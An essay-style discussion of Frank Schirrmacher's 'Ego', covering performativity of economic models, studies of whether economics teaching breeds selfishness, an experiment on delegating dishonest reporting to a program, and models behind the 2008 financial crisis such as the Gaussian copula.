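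Callon himself meant something more limited by "performative". In *The Laws of the Markets* (1998) he discusses a strawberry market in the Sologne, in central France, which the sociologist Marie-France Garcia had studied. The growers used to sell to dealers they knew. In the early 1980s an adviser trained in economics helped them set up an auction, with buyers and sellers in separate rooms and the prices on an electronic board. Growers and buyers began to trade much as economics textbooks describe. Callon attributes this to the building, the board and the rules, so there is no reason to expect the growers to behave the same way elsewhere. A grower could bargain hard at the auction and still help his neighbours outside it.

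The sociologist Donald MacKenzie looked for the same effect in Black and Scholes's option formula, first with Yuval Millo in 2003 and then in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). To use the formula, a trader needs the share price, the price agreed in the option, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, or how much its price tends to vary. Only the volatility is uncertain. At an interest rate of zero, the formula values the right to buy a $100 share for $100 in a year's time at about $8 if the volatility is 20 per cent a year, and about $12 if it is 30 per cent. A trader can also work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility it implies. Since a share has only one volatility, all options on it that expire on the same day should imply the same figure.

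Option prices did not match the Black-Scholes formula at first. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, one trader found prices 30 to 40 per cent above the formula's. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders carried onto the floor. They sold options that looked expensive and bought those that looked cheap, which pushed prices towards the formula. Trading also became cheaper, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic. By the late 1970s the typical gap was about 2 per cent. Since the crash of 1987, however, options that protect against a steep fall have cost more than the formula predicts. MacKenzie suspects that portfolio insurance, which was based on option theory, helped to cause the crash. He uses the term "counterperformativity" for cases like this, in which using a theory makes the market fit it less well.

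MacKenzie's explanation is better than the possibility that the formula was correct all along and traders took a few years to find out, since it is then hard to see why it stopped being correct in 1987. His explanation is good evidence that a model can change a market. But the change was in prices, and options traders had already wanted to make money before 1973. MacKenzie and Millo even found that the exchange depended on people who did not behave like homo oeconomicus. Its founders worked hard for a benefit they had to share with everyone else, and traders on the floor shunned those who broke their word.

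### What economics does to students

The economist Karl Homann wrote that homo oeconomicus would be the right tool of analysis even if mass psychological testing failed to find a single one. Pfriem (2013), in *Weltlosigkeit überwinden*, replies that such "as if" models influence people all the more. He relies on a 1993 study by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, which he says showed that students trained in such models go on to act on them.

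Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students at Cornell University play the prisoner's dilemma for money. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. Economics students betrayed their partners 60 per cent of the time and other students 39 per cent. When players could promise each other to cooperate, the difference almost disappeared, although nobody could enforce the promises.

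Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. To find out whether the teaching mattered, the three researchers questioned two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class at the beginning and end of a term. They asked, for example, whether the students would return a lost envelope containing $100. Students whose lecturer specialised in game theory moved towards dishonest answers more often than the astronomy students did. Those taught by a development economist were in between.

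In 1996, Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen left 64 envelopes, each containing $10, in classrooms at George Washington University to see whether students would return them. Students in economics classes returned 56 per cent of theirs, and students in other classes returned 31 per cent. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to rely on what people say they would do.

Larger studies mostly suggest that economics students are less generous because of who chooses the subject. Every term, students in Zurich could give 7 francs to a fund for needy students and 5 to one for foreign students. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier reported in 2003 that business students gave less often from the start, and that studying economics did not make people give less. In 2011, Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found the same for economics majors at the University of Washington, but students of other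 subjects became less generous after taking an economics course. More recently, Daniele Girardi and three colleagues followed students in four microeconomics courses and found no discernible effect on selfishness.

The best evidence that teaching matters comes from John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee, who in 2018 gave randomly chosen people a brief lesson on self-interest and strategy. The lesson made them more selfish in three of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. But they played soon after the lesson, so the effect may not last.

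An experiment that Rubinstein published in 2006 is closer to what Schirrmacher feared. Students imagined managing a company with 196 workers, where dismissing 96 of them would raise profits fivefold. A table showed the profit for various numbers of dismissals. Nearly half of the economics students chose the most profitable number, but only about 15 per cent of the philosophy and mathematics students did. When Rubinstein replaced the table with a formula for the profit, most students, including most of the mathematicians, treated the decision as a calculus problem and maximised the profit.

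### When a program does the work

These students learned from lecturers or a sheet of paper. Someone who uses a shopping site or a trading app never sees the model inside it, so Schirrmacher needs separate evidence that automated systems affect people the same way.

In 2018 Mike Farjam and Oliver Kirchkamp reported an experiment in which people traded an asset on a laboratory market. Price bubbles were smaller when the traders expected some of the others to be programs, so merely believing that machines were present made people behave more like the textbook trader. This gives Schirrmacher's case about markets a little support, though trading more sensibly is not the same as being more selfish.

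Nils Köbis and colleagues came closer in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned more. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others left the reporting to a program and only set its goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them ask for profit without telling the program to lie. Fewer than one in six of them were honest.

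Schirrmacher would have recognised that scale, but the program may not have made anyone greedier. It may only have given people a more comfortable way to act on greed they already had. His "decades-long training in egoism" would have to affect how people treat a colleague or a stranger when the program is switched off. To test that, researchers would have to follow similar people for years, some who worked with such systems and some who did not.

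## What did his argument have to do with the 2008 crisis?

In the preface to *Ego*, Schirrmacher calls the financial crisis "just a symptom" and "the first case of a system failure of the information economy". He thought governments might well sort out the banks, and people would then go about their business again. He was more worried about societies that work like markets and treat their members as specimens of homo oeconomicus, because he expected them to be as unstable as markets are. His first chapter describes greedy investment bankers and selfish hedge fund managers as symptoms too, of something let loose during the arms race.

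English readers could easily miss this, partly because Somers mistranslated the sentence about what prompted the book. Polity, the English publisher, also advertised the book as a history running from RAND's war games to the stock-market trading techniques that caused the crash of 2008. Schirrmacher makes no such claim in the preface or the opening chapters.

### Who pays for the banks

Schirrmacher reached his view of the crisis in stages, and the first had little to do with computers. In July 2011 Charles Moore (2011), Margaret Thatcher's authorised biographer, wrote in *I'm starting to think that the Left might actually be right* that after more than 30 years as a journalist he had to ask whether the left was correct to call the free market a set-up. Britain was then in the middle of the phone-hacking scandal at Rupert Murdoch's News of the World, and the euro was in trouble. Moore complained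 that the banks lost their customers' money and government guarantees saved them from punishment. He wrote that a system that claimed to advance the many had been "perverted in order to enrich the few".

Three weeks later Schirrmacher used Moore's headline for his own essay in the FAZ's Sunday edition, quoted him at length and agreed with him. In *Left-Wing Friends from the Right*, the graphic artist Klaus Staeck (2011) was surprised to find himself citing a co-publisher of the FAZ in support of a tirade. He credited Schirrmacher with the line that globalisation now means banks seize the profits and spread the losses over every taxpayer, but Sebastian Friedrich attributes it to Moore in *Krisenzeiten*, a left-wing critique of the FAZ's arts pages from June 2012.

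Friedrich did not believe that either man had moved left. Moore certainly hadn't, since a week after his column he still counted himself among "those of us who support capitalism" in *The Spectator's Notes* and merely disliked the word (Moore, 2011). Schirrmacher's essay praised Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister behind West Germany's post-war "social market economy", and Friedrich read it as a plea to restore conservatism. He thought the FAZ attacked finance to protect the reputation of the rest of capitalism, and that it could borrow ideas from the left because the left was too weak to be dangerous.

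That is a convincing reading of the August essay, but it fits *Ego* less well. In the book, Schirrmacher attacks an idea of the person that economists apply to every market, including Erhard's, and he writes in the preface that information capitalism has harnessed the real economy as well. Still, he proposes no alternative to markets in the opening chapters, so Friedrich need not have withdrawn much.

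### "Democracy is junk"

At the end of October 2011 the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, announced a referendum on the austerity terms that euro-zone leaders had just agreed in Brussels. Politicians and investors were appalled. Schirrmacher, appalled by their reaction, published "Demokratie ist Ramsch" within a day or so. The Paris website Presseurop translated the title as "Democracy has junk status". The blogger Erich Kofmel (2011), in *Article: Democracy has junk status*, objected that the German simply means that democracy is junk.

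In the extract that Kofmel reproduced, Schirrmacher described "a power struggle between the primacy of economics and the primacy of politics", which politics was losing fast. He feared that a supposedly higher financial logic was wiping out the moral conventions of the post-war period, and compared this to the early stages of the twentieth century's authoritarian crises. In a passage that Friedrich quoted, he also asked whether people couldn't see that they were letting rating agencies, analysts and banking associations judge democratic decisions.

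Events soon seemed to prove him right. Albrecht von Lucke (2011), in *Souverän ohne Volk*, describes how share prices plunged, Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy intervened, and Papandreou withdrew the referendum and lost office. Within days Silvio Berlusconi had lost office too, after investors demanded ever higher interest on Italian bonds. Lucke calls it a putsch by the markets.

In the middle of that November, Schirrmacher reviewed *Debt*, by the anarchist anthropologist David Graeber, and called it a "liberation". Friedrich reports that he liked how Graeber freed readers from having to answer the system in its own terms of apparent economic rationality. Schirrmacher had moved from asking in August who paid for the banks to asking why everybody reasoned like a bank, which is the question of *Ego*.

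### States at the poker table

*Ego* adds a theory of why politics was losing. Schirrmacher treats governments as players in the same game as traders and their programs. He writes that entire states send out false signals to confuse the markets, and that bluffing has become normal, if only "to reassure the market". In the German preface, he says the euro crisis has amputated the sovereign rights of European states and parliaments, which he sees as part of the "operative logic" of information capitalism rather than a mistake.

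He gives no examples there, but they are easy to find. Greece first reported a 2009 budget deficit of under 4 per cent of national income, but the final figure was above 15. Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the meetings of euro-zone finance ministers, said in 2011 that when things become serious, you have to lie.

Governments and lenders can also play a game in which fear of default makes default more likely. This happens if enough lenders respond to that fear by asking for more interest, and none of them has to be malicious or even mistaken. Italy's public debt in 2011 was about 120 per cent of its annual national income. At 4 per cent interest, such a debt costs 4.8 per cent of national income a year. At 7 per cent, the level that Italian ten-year bonds passed that November, it costs 8.4 per cent once the government has refinanced all of it.

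In July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Interest rates in Italy and Spain fell, and the bank has never had to buy a bond under the programme it announced that September. This illustrates well how a market can be a game of signals. It also counts against Schirrmacher's argument, because a public institution won. If the loss of sovereignty had been part of the logic of information capitalism, a central banker's statement should not have been enough to stop it.

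The economist Paul De Grauwe had offered a plainer explanation in 2011. Spain was paying more to borrow than Britain, although its debt was smaller relative to its economy and the same funds, using the same computers, were lending to both. De Grauwe attributed the difference to Britain having its own central bank, which could always supply the pounds to repay lenders.

Other critics of the markets also made their case without game theory. Von Lucke argues that European states really lost their sovereignty when they spent billions rescuing the banks without taking control of them in return. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck (2011) blames states' dependence on the goodwill of private investors on a long addiction to borrowing and on the private debts that governments then had to take over in the crisis. He also recalls that Rolf Breuer, then head of Deutsche Bank, had already described financial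 markets as a kind of "fifth power" in 2000. Both accounts explain why a finance minister has to worry about what lenders think, while Schirrmacher's poker game describes how such a minister then behaves.

In his review of *Ego*, Jens Berger objected that the system had not failed but had gained power. Schirrmacher partly agrees without noticing it, because he calls the crisis a system failure but also says that the damage to parliaments was part of how the system operates. These two claims are consistent only if the system failed the public while working well for someone else. It did not work well for the shareholders of Lehman Brothers, who lost everything. But JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008 and came out of the crisis larger, so Berger has a point about the banks that survived.

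### What the American inquiry found

The fullest official account of the causes is the January 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up. It begins with lenders who gave mortgages to people who could not repay them. The lenders were not very concerned about this because they sold the loans on. Banks bundled the loans into bonds, and rating agencies, which the banks paid, rated most of the bonds as almost free of risk. Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

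Heavy borrowing made the losses more dangerous. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion of debts, so a 3 per cent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out that capital. It was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, from lenders who could refuse to renew the loans the next morning. Derivatives spread the risk further. The insurer AIG had sold protection on mortgage securities, through contracts called credit default swaps, without setting aside the money to pay claims. The American government committed more than $180 billion to keep it from collapsing.

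Four of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission dissented from its report. Three of them gave more weight to a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed American housing policy. Neither they nor the majority listed fast trading among the causes. Dealers mostly sold mortgage bonds by telephone or electronic message, and in the worst weeks they hardly sold them at all. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer tell what their American mortgage securities were worth. High-frequency firms were already active in the share market by then, but their best-known disaster, the flash crash, came in 2010.

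The commission's view of the bankers was close to Schirrmacher's. It held many of them responsible but thought it simplistic to blame the crisis on greed. It took the opposite view from his on machines, concluding that the crisis was the result of human action and inaction, "not of Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire".

### Three days in August 2007

Trading programs did have a crisis in the week when BNP Paribas froze its funds. Several quantitative hedge funds, which use statistical models to pick shares, lost heavily from Tuesday 7 August to Thursday 9 August, although the American share market rose on the first two of those days. A Goldman Sachs fund lost around 30 per cent in a week, and the bank and a few outside investors put in $3 billion to support it. Goldman's finance director, David Viniar, said that his staff were seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a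 row. If prices followed a bell curve, nobody would expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe.

The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tried to reconstruct what had happened. They couldn't see the funds' trades, so they tested a simple strategy of a similar kind on past prices. The strategy was to buy, each day, the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. It lost 6.85 per cent over the three days and made 5.92 per cent on the Friday. A fund that had borrowed to trade on four times that scale would have lost about a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening.

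Khandani and Lo suspected that one large fund had sold its shares quickly, perhaps to cover mortgage losses elsewhere. They thought the sale moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds sold too. Friday's recovery supports this explanation, since bad news about the companies would not have disappeared overnight.

This episode is the closest link between automated trading and the crisis, and the damage probably spread from mortgages to the trading programs. It also fits poorly with Schirrmacher's picture of traders deciphering one another's intentions, because the funds lost money partly by failing to consider how many rivals owned the same shares.

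### A formula for bundled mortgages

A better case for Schirrmacher doesn't depend on speed. He writes in his preface that the whole world has now seen the weaknesses of models that economists had recently presented as truths. He doesn't name the models, but the most notorious is the Gaussian copula. David X. Li, a mathematician at a company spun off from JPMorgan, applied it to bad debts in 2000.

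Li's problem was that borrowers tend to default together. In the simplest version of the formula, each borrower has a score

X = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z,

where M is the state of the economy, Z is the borrower's private luck, and both are random numbers from a bell curve. The borrower defaults if X falls below a certain threshold. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation. At 0 each borrower's fate is separate, and at 1 they all sink or swim together.

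Suppose a bank bundles thousands of mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and sells a "senior" bond that loses money only if more than 20 per cent of them default. If ρ is 0.05, the formula puts the chance of a loss at about one in 9,000. If ρ is 0.2, the chance is about one in 43, which makes an extremely safe bond a risky one even though each borrower is no more likely to default.

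The result therefore depended heavily on ρ, which nobody could observe. Analysts had to estimate it from past defaults or market prices, mostly from years when American house prices were rising and a borrower in difficulty could sell the house. When prices fell across the whole country, borrowers in Florida and Nevada got into trouble at the same time. The bell curve added to the problem because, under it, extreme events rarely happen together even when ρ is fairly high. Banks had also bundled the riskier slices of many mortgage bonds into new bonds, which the agencies again rated highly, assuming that the slices would not all fail at once.

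Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who studied the option formula, added in 2011 that the ratings helped to undermine their own accuracy. Because highly rated bonds were easy to sell, lenders made more and worse loans, and the records behind the ratings no longer described the borrowers. Neither fast computers nor predators were needed for the model to change the market it was meant to measure.

A similar failure had happened in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners included Myron Scholes, lost more than $4 billion on trades it had judged safe using its models. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to organise a rescue.

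Not everybody trusted the formula. Li himself warned in 2005 that believing everything that came out of it was the most dangerous thing. MacKenzie and Taylor Spears later interviewed people who built such models for banks and found that many knew the faults well. The banks kept the formula partly because traders, accountants and managers needed an agreed way to value a deal, and bonuses depended on that value. Emanuel Derman, a physicist who had gone to Goldman Sachs, co-wrote an oath in 2009 in which financial modellers promise to remember that the world does not satisfy their equations. Schirrmacher gave him a regular column in the FAZ in 2012. In *german models*, Derman (2012) opened with "bad days for models of the social world", using "models" to mean people to look up to.

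Borrowers in Li's formula default when a random number is low enough, so they make no choices, selfish or otherwise. Homo oeconomicus appears in the regulators' thinking instead. In October 2008 Alan Greenspan, who had run the US Federal Reserve for 18 years, told Congress that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their own shareholders. He had treated a bank as one calculating person, but its employees had their own interests, and many had collected their bonuses years before the loans went bad.
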